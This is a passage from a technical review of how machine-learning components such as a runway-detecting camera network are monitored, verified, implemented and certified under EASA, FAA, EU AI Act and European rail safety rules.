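| Operational design domain | Whether conditions match the written domain | Compares the aircraft's position and orientation with the limits of the landing cone | Fog or a dirty lens, because the data include no weather records |
| Out of distribution | Whether the image resembles the training images | Compares brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges with their usual ranges | A strange scene with ordinary values, such as a motorway |
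| Out of model scope | Whether the network is behaving as it does when it is right | Compares values from the network's last layer with those from correct detections | An error that produces ordinary values |

The first two run before the network and the third runs after it. Many researchers use "out of distribution" for the third kind as well, but a network can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would therefore raise false alarms and miss some errors.

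Dario and colleagues tested the monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the detector's training data. They also made 15 altered copies of each image, with fog, noise, two kinds of blur or a change in brightness, each at three strengths. They measured how many dangerous images each monitor filtered out, how many it let through, and how many good images it rejected. These measures are more useful to a safety engineer than the number of unfamiliar images a monitor detects.

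Only 7,868 of the initial 12,212 LARD training images lay inside the landing cone, so a domain monitor with those limits would have rejected 36% of the data meant to train the detector on landings.

The second monitor would also raise frequent alarms. If it flags the most extreme 1% of values for each of the four image properties, it could reject up to 4% of ordinary images. At ten images a second, that is up to one alarm every 2.5 seconds, or 48 in a two-minute approach. Designers can require several alarms in a row before the system acts, but this delays the response, and alarms on consecutive images are not independent.

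### Checking the answer against geometry

A monitor can also check whether the network's answer is physically possible. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, adapted a method that satellite navigation receivers use to detect a faulty signal:

1. The network estimates where the runway's four corners are in the image and how large each error is likely to be.
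2. A conventional program finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit those points, given the real runway's dimensions.
3. It calculates where the corners would appear from there and subtracts the network's estimates.
4. It scales each difference by the expected error, then squares and adds the results.
5. It rejects the network's answer if the total is above a threshold.

The corners give eight numbers, and the aircraft's position and orientation have six unknowns, which leaves two for a consistency check. If the network estimates its errors correctly, and those errors follow a bell curve, the total exceeds a threshold *t* by chance with probability e^(−*t*/2). A threshold of 13.8 therefore gives about one false alarm in 1,000 images.

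The false alarm rate depends heavily on the error estimates. Valentin and colleagues found that theirs should be about 20% larger. Without that correction, the total is 1.2², or 1.44, times too large, and false alarms rise from one in 1,000 images to about one in 120. At ten images a second, that is one every 12 seconds instead of one every 100 seconds.

In one failure, the network placed the far end of a runway 184 metres too near. The researchers added errors of the same size to the answers for their validation images, and the totals were clearly separate from those for the unaltered answers. They show the two distributions but don't choose a threshold, so the test gives no detection or false-alarm rate. They also split their images between training and validation at random. Dario and colleagues avoided a random split because images of one runway are so alike that training data effectively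 leak into the validation set. The error estimates may therefore be worse on new runways.

The method also cannot detect errors that make the runway look as it would from a different position or angle, and these account for six of the eight independent ways the corner coordinates can be wrong. If the network shifts all four corners to where they would appear from 20 metres further left, the geometry is consistent and the answer passes. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check weakens as the corner errors become more correlated and fails completely if they are perfectly correlated. Using more points on the runway would help, since each adds two coordinates and no unknowns. But a network that accurately outlined a parallel runway of the same size would still pass, and only another source of position data could reveal the mistake.

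### When a false alarm is a hazard

Suppose the monitor that catches 99% of dangerous errors also raises a false alarm on 1% of good approaches. In 10,000 approaches, it would trigger about 101 go-arounds, of which only one would be necessary. It would therefore reduce risk only if acting on a wrong position were more than about 100 times as dangerous as going around.

False alarms can affect many aircraft at once. If haze at an airport triggers the monitor, every aircraft approaching may go around within the same half hour, and each will meet the same haze on its second attempt. Pilots who have gone around many times unnecessarily may also start to override the monitor. Valentin and colleagues warn that excessive alerts could make a system unusable.

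Doubling the geometry check's threshold from 13.8 to 27.6 increases the largest discrepancy that passes by only 41%. If errors follow a bell curve, it also reduces false alarms from one in 1,000 images to one in a million. But that reduction depends on how often very rare errors occur, and the bell curve fitted Balduzzi and colleagues' network worst for those errors.

### Two channels that fail together

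A manufacturer could instead install two complete channels and have the aircraft go around whenever they disagree. If each channel fails once in 100,000 hours, its probability of failing in a given hour is 10⁻⁵. If the failures are independent, the probability that both channels fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, or once in 10 billion hours.

Now suppose that a share *β* of each channel's failures has a cause that also makes the other fail. With *λ* for the failure rate of one channel, the probability that both fail in the same hour is about

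*βλ* + ((1 − *β*)*λ*)²

| Share of failures in common | Both fail, per hour | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻¹⁰ | – |
| 0.01% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 11 times worse |
| 0.1% | 10⁻⁸ | 100 times worse |
| 1% | 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 times worse |
| 10% | 10⁻⁶ | 10,000 times worse |

To meet the target of 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic failure, the channels can share no more than about one failure in 11,000. Confirming this with 95% confidence takes about 33,000 failures of one channel (by the rule of 3/*p*), none of which the other shares. At one failure per 100,000 hours, collecting them would take 3.3 billion hours, about as long as testing the pair directly. Redundancy therefore doesn't avoid the limits of testing unless there is another reason to believe the channels are independent.

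Butler and Finelli also argued that experiments cannot establish that separately written programs fail independently at such low failure rates, and that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it.

Two networks trained on the same images probably have more in common than two programs written by different teams. Any wrong labels or missing conditions in the data affect both networks, even if their training starts from different random weights. Different training data should help more, since Bougacha and colleagues found that a detector's weaknesses depended strongly on the source of its images. There seems to be no published figure for how often separately trained runway detectors fail together.

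A first estimate of how often two detectors fail together would be easy to get. If each misses 1% of 10,000 test images and they fail independently, they should have about one missed image in common. If they have 40 in common, they share 40% of their failures, and adding the second detector reduces the miss rate only from 1% to 0.4%. A second channel of a different kind, such as satellite navigation, is more promising because haze and worn runway markings do not affect it.

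A back-up can also fail unnoticed. If a monitor fails once in 100,000 hours and mechanics test it every 1,000 hours, a failure can go undetected until the next test, and the average chance that the monitor is broken at any moment is 0.5%. If the system it monitors also fails once in 100,000 hours, the system will fail while the monitor is broken at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, 500 times the rate at which both would fail in the same hour.

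### Describing exactly what the network computes

The evidence so far concerns a model running on a development computer. The aircraft has a different processor and needs code that meets DO-178C. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that developers must document every change they make when moving the model to the aircraft and show that none degrades the model's behaviour. Changing the computer later requires a new analysis.

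The programmers first need an exact description of the network. Many training tools can export one in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a file format that lists a network's operations, their order and the weights. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) counts 193 available operations. According to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), ONNX still has no formal semantics, meaning a mathematical definition of what each operation does.

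The gaps can change results. An 8-bit integer can hold values from −128 to 127, so 127 + 1 does not fit. One program might keep the result at 127, and another might wrap round to −128. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, found that ONNX does not define what should happen in such cases. They set out four levels of detail for a description:

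1. The mathematical formulas.
2. The number formats, and what happens when a result does not fit.
3. The order of every addition and multiplication, and the approximations used for functions such as exponentials.
4. The processor instructions and registers that carry out each step.

IRT Saint Exupéry and Airbus jointly lead a working group on a safety profile for ONNX, called SONNX (*Proposition stage IRT*, IRT Saint Exupéry, 2025). *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) already mentions the plan for an aeronautical profile. An offshoot of the project, *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, describes each operation in prose and then in the formal language Why3. Its developers prove that a practical version matches the mathematical definition and extract C code from that version. They have covered only some of the operations so far,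 and their example of a complete model is a logistic regression, which is far simpler than a runway detector.

Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, object that SONNX introduces a format few machine learning engineers use, and that fixing each algorithm rules out optimisations for particular processors. Valot is also a co-author of the main SONNX paper. The first objection may be premature, since the group's stated aim in DATE's *W03.3 SONNX*, the summary of a conference talk, is to meet safety needs without diverging from the ONNX standard. The second points to a trade-off, because the order of operations affects both the speed and the answer.

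### Rounding differences

The order of additions matters because computers round the results. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so adding 1 twice changes nothing. Adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218. A network does millions of such additions, and a different compiler or processor may order them differently.

Valot and colleagues' 2025 paper handles this with an error budget. Suppose a model's average error may be at most 0.07, and the trained model's is 0.053. If no output on the aircraft differs from the trained model's by more than 0.017, the average error cannot exceed the limit. They calculated such a budget for each performance measure of a network that estimates an aircraft's weight, and the tightest was 0.008. They then compared outputs on 4,288 test samples:

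| Number format | Largest difference from the trained model | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, on an avionics processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point with fewer digits (bfloat16) | 0.02 | No |
| 16-bit integers | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integers | 0.002 | Yes |
| 12-bit integers | 0.02 | No |

Rounding in the usual 32-bit format is therefore a minor problem for this network, and the risk comes from storing numbers in fewer bits to save memory or time. The differences were measured on test samples, so an unusual input could produce a larger one. The researchers suggest that future work might prove a limit on the difference.

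For a later version of the weight estimator, Valot and colleagues set the stricter requirement that the installed model's outputs match the trained model's bit for bit. Eight of nine builds on two processors met it on the test set. The ninth failed because it used an instruction that multiplies and adds in one step, rounding once instead of twice, and turning that instruction off restored the match. With identical outputs, the team could use the trained model's test results as evidence for the installed model.

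The team also replaced the network's usual functions with ones that limit values to between 0 and 1, which made it easier to implement. They used a formal method to show that intermediate results stay within the range of the chosen number formats. The weights are in a separate data file, and the code must work for any weights below a set size, so the manufacturer can retrain the network without changing the program. The formal analysis shows only that new weights within this limit will not cause an overflow. The retrained network could still estimate the helicopter's weight badly, so it needs its own performance tests.

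### Worst-case execution time

A late answer can be as harmful as a wrong one, so developers must know a program's worst-case execution time, the longest it can take on a given processor. Networks are in one respect easier to time than ordinary programs, because they do the same multiplications for every input. The hardware makes timing difficult, because the time to fetch a number depends on whether it is already in fast memory and whether another processor core is using the same connection.

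*ACETONE* (De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues, 2022) introduced a tool that turns a trained network into C code with a traceable structure. A separate program, OTAWA, can then calculate a limit on the code's execution time. ACETONE originally produced code for a single core. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) divided an image-recognition network among four cores. The cores follow a fixed timetable, and flags in shared memory make each core wait for the data it needs.

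| | One core | Four cores | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated limit, whole network | 29.0 billion cycles | 26.8 billion | 8% |
| Calculated limit, part that can run in parallel | 4.81 billion | 2.60 billion | 46% |
| Measured, whole network | 2.42 billion | 2.22 billion | 8% |
| Measured, part that can run in parallel | 272 million | 186 million | 31% |

The overall gain is small because two early layers account for 83% of the calculated time, and the schedule does not divide them. The measured and calculated figures are not comparable, because OTAWA does not support the processor used in the test, so Aït-Aïssa and colleagues calculated the limits for a different processor. They also allowed a margin for the cores slowing each other down instead of studying this effect in detail.

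The measurements suggest that this margin matters. Loading the input took more than three times as long when four cores competed for memory. In another layer, one run out of ten took about twice as long as the others. A manufacturer who stopped after nine runs could have missed this, so the longest time measured is not a safe limit.

Speed is also a problem. At a clock rate of 1 GHz, 2.22 billion cycles take 2.2 seconds, during which an airliner on approach travels about 150 metres. If a camera takes ten images a second, each image must be processed in a tenth of a second, which is more than 20 times faster. The helicopter weight estimator has a limit of one millisecond. Its developers did not find this difficult to meet, but the estimator processes only 350 numbers at a time.

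### Graphics processors

Graphics processors could close this gap by doing thousands of multiplications at once, but they make timing and rounding harder to predict. Many operations compete for memory, and chip makers often publish little about how their products schedule work. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues say that aviation is still moving from single-core to multi-core processors and is not ready for dedicated accelerators.

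Researchers are working to supply the missing evidence. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* extends a model's description to include how work is divided between processing units, so that engineers can trace each part of a parallel program to the original network, and gives an example on a graphics processor. ANITI's *Objectives of the chair* describes a group, led by researchers from ONERA and Airbus, that is developing predictable code for graphics processors and other accelerators. The group also wants to account for hardware limits from the start of training, for instance when choosing layer sizes, and is studying how to make networks small enough to verify.

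For the runway camera, a smaller network might be the quickest way to meet the time limit on a processor that authorities already accept. If the smaller network misses more runways, the monitor will have to catch more errors.

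## Aviation's rules for learned components and the first approvals

By autumn 2026, neither EASA nor the FAA had adopted rules specific to learned components. A manufacturer seeking approval for one has to agree with the authority on what evidence is enough for each project. EASA published general guidance first and then applied it to early applications, while the FAA prefers to start with simple applications and derive general guidance from them. Both take part in the committee drafting an industry standard, which is now late.

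### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

In EASA's definition, quoted by Bezzecchi and colleagues, learning assurance consists of all the planned, systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in a data-driven learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements "at a specified level of performance", generalise well enough and be robust enough. Most of this mirrors development assurance for ordinary software, but the phrase about performance is new. Unlike a conventional program, which must give the right answer every time to be correct, a runway detector is correct if it misses runways no more often than its requirements allow.

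Conventional development follows a V. Engineers go down the left side from the system's requirements to the detailed design, build the product at the bottom, and go up the right side, testing larger and larger parts against the matching requirements. Developers of a learned component need a second V because they build it twice, first by training a model and then by converting it into a form the aircraft's computer can run. The two Vs form a W, with a frozen and verified model at the middle peak.

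The table follows the runway camera through the W. The mistakes in the last column are illustrative.

| Stage | Work on the runway camera | A mistake this stage could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for the component | Turn the target of one missed runway in 10,000 approaches into requirements for the network, and define its operational design domain | The domain includes dusk, but nobody has said how accurate the network must be at dusk |
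| Data management | Collect, label and split the images, and check them against quality requirements | There are no images of wet runways |
| Training | Choose and train the network, recording the data, settings and software | Nobody can tell which data produced the current version |
| Verification of the trained model | Measure performance on independent images, and check generalisation and robustness | The network misses runways at airports it has not seen |
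| Implementation | Write the onboard code under DO-178C and design any special chip under DO-254 | Storing numbers in fewer bits shifts the runway's corners |
| Verification on the aircraft's computer | Compare the installed model with the trained one | Answers arrive too late |
| Verification of the system | Test the camera together with its monitor and the pilot's display | The display shows an old runway position after the camera has lost sight of the runway |

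All these stages share one permitted failure rate. If the network completes 60,000 independent test approaches without missing a runway, the result shows with 95% confidence that it misses no more than one runway in 20,000. That limit is half of the permitted rate, so the other half has to cover late answers, conversion errors and good detections that the monitor wrongly rejects.

EASA also expects applicants to quantify how well the model generalises. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, this usually takes extensive testing and theoretical analysis. But EASA's MLEAP project found the theoretical limits inconclusive for deep networks, so most of the evidence for a camera-based model will have to come from independent test images.

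Applicants have to qualify the training software only if they claim that it reliably produces a safe model. EASA prefers that they rely on the software as little as possible and concentrate on the finished model. This is practical because nobody has to prove that a large machine learning library is free of errors if the model it produced passes its tests.

Installing a trained model can introduce errors that no single team would notice. If part of the network runs in software and part on a special chip, each part could pass its own tests while the two together output different corners from the trained model. The draft industry standard therefore requires developers to compare the installed and trained models after combining the parts.

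### How much authority the system has

EASA sorts AI systems into levels by how much authority they take over from people. In September, EASA (2026) gave Asian and Pacific aviation authorities a summary of the four main levels. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal blog post about the agency's latest guidance, explains the sublevels. The examples are illustrative.

| Level | Role of the system | What a runway camera might do |
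|---|---|---|
| 0 | Processes information in the background, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Record the state of runway markings |
| 1A | Helps a person perceive the situation | Outline the runway on the pilot's display |
| 1B | Helps a person choose what to do | Advise the pilot to go around |
| 2A | Acts automatically towards the person's goal, under supervision | Steer along the approach that the pilot selected |
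| 2B | Shares a goal and an understanding of the situation with the person, who can still override it | Agree a change of runway with the pilot, then fly the new approach |
| 3A | Has full authority, with a person at a distance who steps in when alerted | Land a drone with a remote supervisor |
| 3B | Has full authority, with nobody involved | Land a drone unsupervised |

The AI level is separate from the assurance level, which depends on the harm a failure could cause. A camera that only outlines the runway is at Level 1A, but in poor visibility a pilot might follow a misplaced outline and crash.

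At first, EASA will accept only learned components that were trained by offline supervised learning and have no part at assurance level A or B. The limit on assurance level rules out any component whose failure could by itself kill someone. A pilot or another instrument will therefore have to be able to catch the first runway cameras' errors in time.

Approvals at the higher AI levels may be a long way off. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035 and expects the first at Level 3B in 2050. If EASA still holds that view, it has written its Level 2 guidance about a decade before it expects any approvals at that level.

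### How the EU AI Act reaches aircraft, trains and cars

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since 1 August 2024. Its requirements for high-risk AI systems, in Articles 8 to 15 (Chapter III, Section 2), cover risk management, data governance, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

These requirements do not apply directly to aircraft, trains or cars. Article 2 leaves such products to their own safety laws, and later articles amend those laws so that future detailed rules on AI safety components must take the requirements into account. Article 108 does this for aviation by amending the regulation that gives EASA its powers. Article 106 amends the directive on railway interoperability, and Articles 107 and 109 amend the regulations on approving motor vehicles and on their general safety. A train builder therefore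 has to wait for the railway rules to change, and cannot satisfy the Act by submitting a separate AI file to an AI regulator.

The Act's classification of AI in regulated products as high-risk was originally due to apply from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. The date when EASA's own rules take effect matters more to an aircraft manufacturer.

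EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for this rulemaking, divides the work into four parts. EASA will first write a general framework that responds to the Act, then means of compliance and guidance to go with it. Next, it will adapt the rules for the areas of aviation named in Article 108, and finally those for other areas, such as aerodromes. The document lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks that EASA intends to amend, covering subjects from airworthiness to ground handling.

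### The first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07

EASA published the general framework on 10 November 2025 as Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. It consists of "detailed specifications" for trustworthy AI, and EASA expects them to maintain the current level of safety.

A drone website summarises the main articles in 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*. According to this summary, the specifications cover Levels 1 and 2 and exclude four kinds of system:

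- Systems whose failure could be catastrophic.
- Systems that keep learning in operation.
- Combinations of machine learning and symbolic reasoning that have a high safety impact.
- AI tools that verify other work without an independent human check.

The last exclusion could affect how developers prepare their evidence. For example, a learned component labelled most of the runway images in LARD's second version. EASA (2026) says that a tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, but should be qualified according to the risk if people rely on its output unchecked.

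Applicants would classify hazards from H1 (deaths) to H5 (no impact) and derive an assurance level between AL2 and AL6. The draft industry standard equates AL3, on a scale used for ground systems, with level C. If EASA is using the same scale, AL2 corresponds to level B, and the proposal would allow components that the agency currently refuses. This inference relies on a second-hand summary, though. In Halldale's article, EASA says only that it will limit the criticality of AI systems at first.

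The agency also tells Halldale that organisations will have to define performance indicators, monitor systems in service and keep records of deviations. They may update a model only by retraining it offline and putting the new version through a controlled change process. In-service monitoring could work well for a large fleet. If aircraft with the runway camera make 30,000 approaches a month, the target rate allows about three missed runways a month. At that rate, ten or more misses in one month would happen by chance only about once in 900 months, so the manufacturer would have good reason to investigate. But images in service arrive without labels, so somebody has to notice the misses.

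The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to part of this approach. It told Halldale that AI may support analysis but people must remain the only decision-makers, and it warned against rules that could give AI systems even limited operational authority. A Level 2 system has such authority because it acts unless a person overrides it. The disagreement is partly about whether the ability to override gives a person real control. A pilot with two seconds to reject a steering command is hardly the decision-maker, although the same can be true with a conventional autopilot.

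AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reported that the consultation would last three months, but it closed in March 2026, about a month late. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments. EASA had also not yet issued its second proposal, planned for 2026, which will connect the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. Until that proposal is in force, aircraft manufacturers have no AI-specific airworthiness rule to comply with.

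### The concept paper's proposed Issue 3

For now, applicants work from EASA's concept papers, which have no legal force. In Issue 2, from March 2024, EASA warns that following the guidance does not guarantee approval. The agency can make parts of the guidance apply to a particular project through a special condition, an extra requirement for a design feature that existing rules do not cover. EASA was already doing this by 2023.

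EASA (2026) released proposed Issue 3 on 3 June and took comments until 12 August. Issue 3 is the last concept paper planned under the agency's current AI roadmap. It adds Level 3 and two further techniques, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. According to mefby, whose post covers the opening chapters, it also allows ready-made large language models but strictly limits how critical their tasks may be.

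EASA accepts that nobody can trace a network's behaviour to requirements, and mefby reports that the agency treats the operational design domain as a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers can then say that an output arose in conditions the system was built to handle, which is much weaker than saying which rule produced it. For example, the faulty two-neuron network gives its wrong answer at 5 metres left of the centreline, well inside its domain. Testers can use the domain to decide where to look for such a fault, but it does not show that they have found it.

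For Level 3, the paper replaces the supervising pilot with remote or delegated oversight. In remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent system monitors the first one. Like any run-time monitor, the independent system could fail in the same conditions as the system it monitors, so the applicant has to show that it does not.

The proposal departs most from current practice by giving credit for a net safety benefit. Certification normally considers what happens when a system fails and ignores the accidents it prevents when it works. If an applicant shows that a system makes operations safer overall, an EASA board could decide, case by case, to lower the system's assurance level by one step. The reduction would not be available for the most catastrophic failures, and the level could not fall below a set minimum.

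There is a good argument for this. Suppose a camera warns light-aircraft pilots about nearby traffic that they would otherwise have to spot by eye. If it fails silently, they are no worse off than today, and a costly approval process could keep it out of their aircraft. However, pilots who trust the warnings may look out of the window less, and a silent failure would then leave them worse off. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists de-skilling among the risks that EASA's ethics assessment already covers. An applicant claiming the credit should have to measure how pilots behave after months with the system, since the benefit could shrink as their habits change.

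The paper also allows "shadow operations", in which a system runs on real flights without influencing them. This could solve much of the runway camera's data problem. A hundred airliners that each land four times a day would take 75 days to complete the 30,000 approaches needed for the camera's target. Those approaches would cover only the airlines' usual airports in a single season, so the trial would have to run longer or include more operators to represent the whole domain.

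### The draft standard ED-324/ARP6983

The joint SAE and EUROCAE committee that wrote the statement of concerns AIR6988 is now drafting a standard that could serve as a detailed means of compliance. The draft is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It fits between ARP4754, which covers the whole system, and the existing software and hardware standards, and leaves all of them unchanged.

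The unit of assurance is the machine learning constituent, which SAE International and EUROCAE define as one or more models together with the data processing they need to run, "considered as a single entity for assurance purposes". A constituent can contain several items, where an item is a single piece of software or hardware. For example, a runway camera's constituent might include a program that resizes images and a special chip that runs the network. A constituent can also be only part of an item, such as a small weight-estimating network inside a larger conventional program.

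Drawing the boundary this way prevents a developer from verifying the network without the code that supplies its inputs. If that code resizes images slightly differently from the code used in training, a good network could fail, and studying its weights would not reveal the cause.

The first issue covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and ground-based air traffic systems. It applies only to supervised models that do not change in service, and to components that the usual functional hazard assessment places at level C or below. The number of objectives rises with the severity of a failure. The committee left out information security and human factors, for which it is preparing separate reports.

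Agreement on the standard has been slow. SAE's first ballot ended on 7 April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE opened a 45-day public consultation that August, when the committee planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026 and publication for June. The committee missed the June date, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

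Even if the committee meets that date, it does not expect to publish the supporting information and worked examples until June 2027. Applicants may need these more than the standard itself, because applicants and regulators can easily agree on an objective such as "the data set is representative" but could argue for months about what evidence meets it.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA worried that the standard would come too late to support its rulemaking. For the agency to recognise it, the standard must continue to cover both aircraft and air traffic systems, deal with learned components from end to end, and reflect practice across the industry, based on research and real certification projects.

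### The FAA and the Collins cruise-level network

The FAA began studying learned components around 2021, a few years after EASA, and held a series of technical meetings with manufacturers in 2022 and 2023. In its 2024 roadmap, which Bezzecchi and colleagues describe, the FAA asks applicants to use the existing rules and methods unless these are clearly inadequate. It will start with models that no longer learn and with low-criticality functions. It considers experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights suitable for gaining experience. It also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility for the system must stay with its designers.

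The FAA and an applicant use an issue paper to settle questions that the rules do not answer. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, used this process for its Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests the best altitude for the flight. A conventional algorithm needs a lot of computation, so Collins used a compact neural network. "We started small," said Ford, who described the project for Collins in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*.

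The function is at level D. If the network suggests a poor altitude and the pilot chooses to follow the advice, the aircraft burns more fuel than necessary. Collins and the FAA chose this low-risk function so that they could work out what new evidence a network needs.

Collins began by sending the FAA a white paper with three kinds of information:

- **Design and use.** The network's structure, its purpose and its operational design domain.
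- **Training.** The data, how Collins had collected and selected them, and the training procedure, including its tools and settings.
- **Performance.** Test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability.

The FAA assessed this within its existing framework and agreed with Collins on how the evidence would show compliance. They recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, project SP06883WI-Q, which applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for particular types of equipment. Being only one part of a larger program did not reduce the network's assurance requirements.

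Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, conclude that novel machine learning algorithms "can be certified under existing processes". The case supports a narrower conclusion, because an issue paper settles how an applicant may show compliance but does not approve the equipment. Dmitriev and colleagues had already found that a frozen network could meet DO-178C's objectives at level D.

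Engineers can also compare the cruise-level network with the conventional algorithm. If the algorithm takes five inputs, such as the aircraft's weight and the wind, and engineers try 50 values of each, there are about 313 million cases. At one second per case, a thousand processors would calculate all the reference answers in less than four days. No algorithm can supply reference answers for every image of a runway, so the Collins agreement offers little help with the hardest part of certifying a camera.

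### What the FAA asks about a model

The FAA's main complaint about the draft standard is that it concentrates on how developers build a model and includes too little on evaluating the model they install. In meetings with manufacturers, the agency described six characteristics that it expects applicants to turn into requirements and support with evidence. The last column gives example questions for a cruise-level network.

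| Characteristic | What the FAA means by it | Question for the network |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs agree with the expected outputs in the modelling data | How far do its suggestions differ from the altitudes in the data? |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside its domain ("intended") and outside it ("unintended") | What does it suggest if the entered weight is impossible? |
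| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error in its predictions | How wrong is it on average for new flights? |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the calculated output is | How sure can engineers be that an answer is within 1,000 feet of the best altitude? |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes slightly | Can one more kilogram of fuel move the suggestion by 4,000 feet? |
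| Data completeness | Whether the modelling data cover all valid inputs | Do the data include heavy aircraft in hot air? |

The definition of behaviour has a gap because it counts every output inside the operational design domain as intended, including wrong ones. The two-neuron network's fault at 5 metres left would therefore count as intended, and engineers would have to catch it under expected error or data completeness instead.

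The FAA has for years accepted DO-178C, which also judges the development process, but that acceptance rests on the record of conventional software. It therefore makes sense for the FAA to ask for more direct evidence about a finished model. The committee describes its draft as performance-based. The dispute seems to be about emphasis, because the W-shaped process already includes tests of both the trained and the installed model. According to AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA*, one purpose of the project on camera-based landing guidance was for the FAA to assess that process for use in future policy.

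The FAA is also exploring an approach that doesn't prescribe a process. In a report for the agency, Paul, Prince and colleagues apply the Overarching Properties to an AI system that helps an aircraft align with the runway. The applicant builds an argument that the system is safe and uses safety assessments at several levels to look for failures specific to machine learning.

If the two authorities continue to ask for different evidence, manufacturers may have to certify the same component twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues fear that the cost could keep useful systems off the market. They recommend joint pilot projects and want each authority to accept the other's findings under the existing US–EU safety agreement. In June 2026, the FAA and EASA agreed to harmonise how they approve advanced technologies and to speed up the introduction of automated flight deck systems. Their leaders will review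 progress regularly, according to *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026). The commitments Ryan describes do not mention machine learning by name.

### Waiting for the first European approval

EASA's first approval has been close for some time. In October 2024, its AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said the agency's framework made it possible to certify a Level 1 system in 2025 (Dubois, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025.

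Dubois writes in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that the first AI system EASA certifies might be a runway overrun awareness and alerting system, which warns the crew when the aircraft may not stop before the end of the runway. A system that detects other air traffic might follow.

There is no public confirmation that EASA has approved either. A September 2026 EASA summary for Asian and Pacific authorities listed the agency's recent AI work but named no approved product, and it said industry was "already" exploring help for aircrew. The summary is not a register of approvals, so this evidence is indirect, but EASA would probably have mentioned a first certification there. The 2025 target was therefore probably missed.

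## Rail: showing that a driverless train is at least as safe

Under European rail law, a company that uses a camera instead of a driver to watch for obstacles may show that the camera is at least as safe as the driver, rather than prove a fixed failure rate. Aircraft manufacturers largely lack this option. The comparison requires knowing how well drivers spot obstacles, which researchers had seldom measured until recently.

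### Three ways to accept a risk

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) governs significant changes to the railway. The company making the change lists every reasonably foreseeable hazard, then shows that each risk is acceptable by one or more of these methods:

- **Code of practice.** The company follows written rules that control the hazard and that the rail industry widely recognises.
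- **Reference system.** It compares the new system with one that has proved acceptably safe in use. The two must have similar functions and interfaces, and work in similar conditions.
- **Explicit risk estimation.** It estimates how often the hazard will cause harm and how serious the harm will be, then compares the result with a set criterion.

The company chooses the method, and the independent assessor may not impose a different one.

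*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015) added numerical targets for the third method. A failure that could directly cause an accident with multiple deaths may occur at most 10⁻⁹ times per operating hour. If the likely accident would kill at least one person but affect very few, the limit is 10⁻⁷. Aviation uses the same figures for catastrophic and hazardous conditions.

### The French rule of overall equivalence

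France has a related principle called GAME, short for *globalement au moins équivalent* (globally at least equivalent), which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing or comparable ones. A 2003 decree made it compulsory for urban systems such as metros, according to *Démonstration GAME*, a guide from STRMTG, the state's technical service for guided transport. The current wording also takes account of progress in good practice and experience in service, so the standard can rise over time.

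The French government's *Décret n° 2017-439 du 30 mars 2017* (2017) applies the same idea to local freight lines. For local passenger lines, *Décret n° 2022-664 du 25 avril 2022* (2022) requires applicants to demonstrate equivalence using the principles of the European regulation. On the main network, *Décret n° 2019-525 du 27 mai 2019* (2019) requires infrastructure managers to apply that regulation when they change their operating rules.

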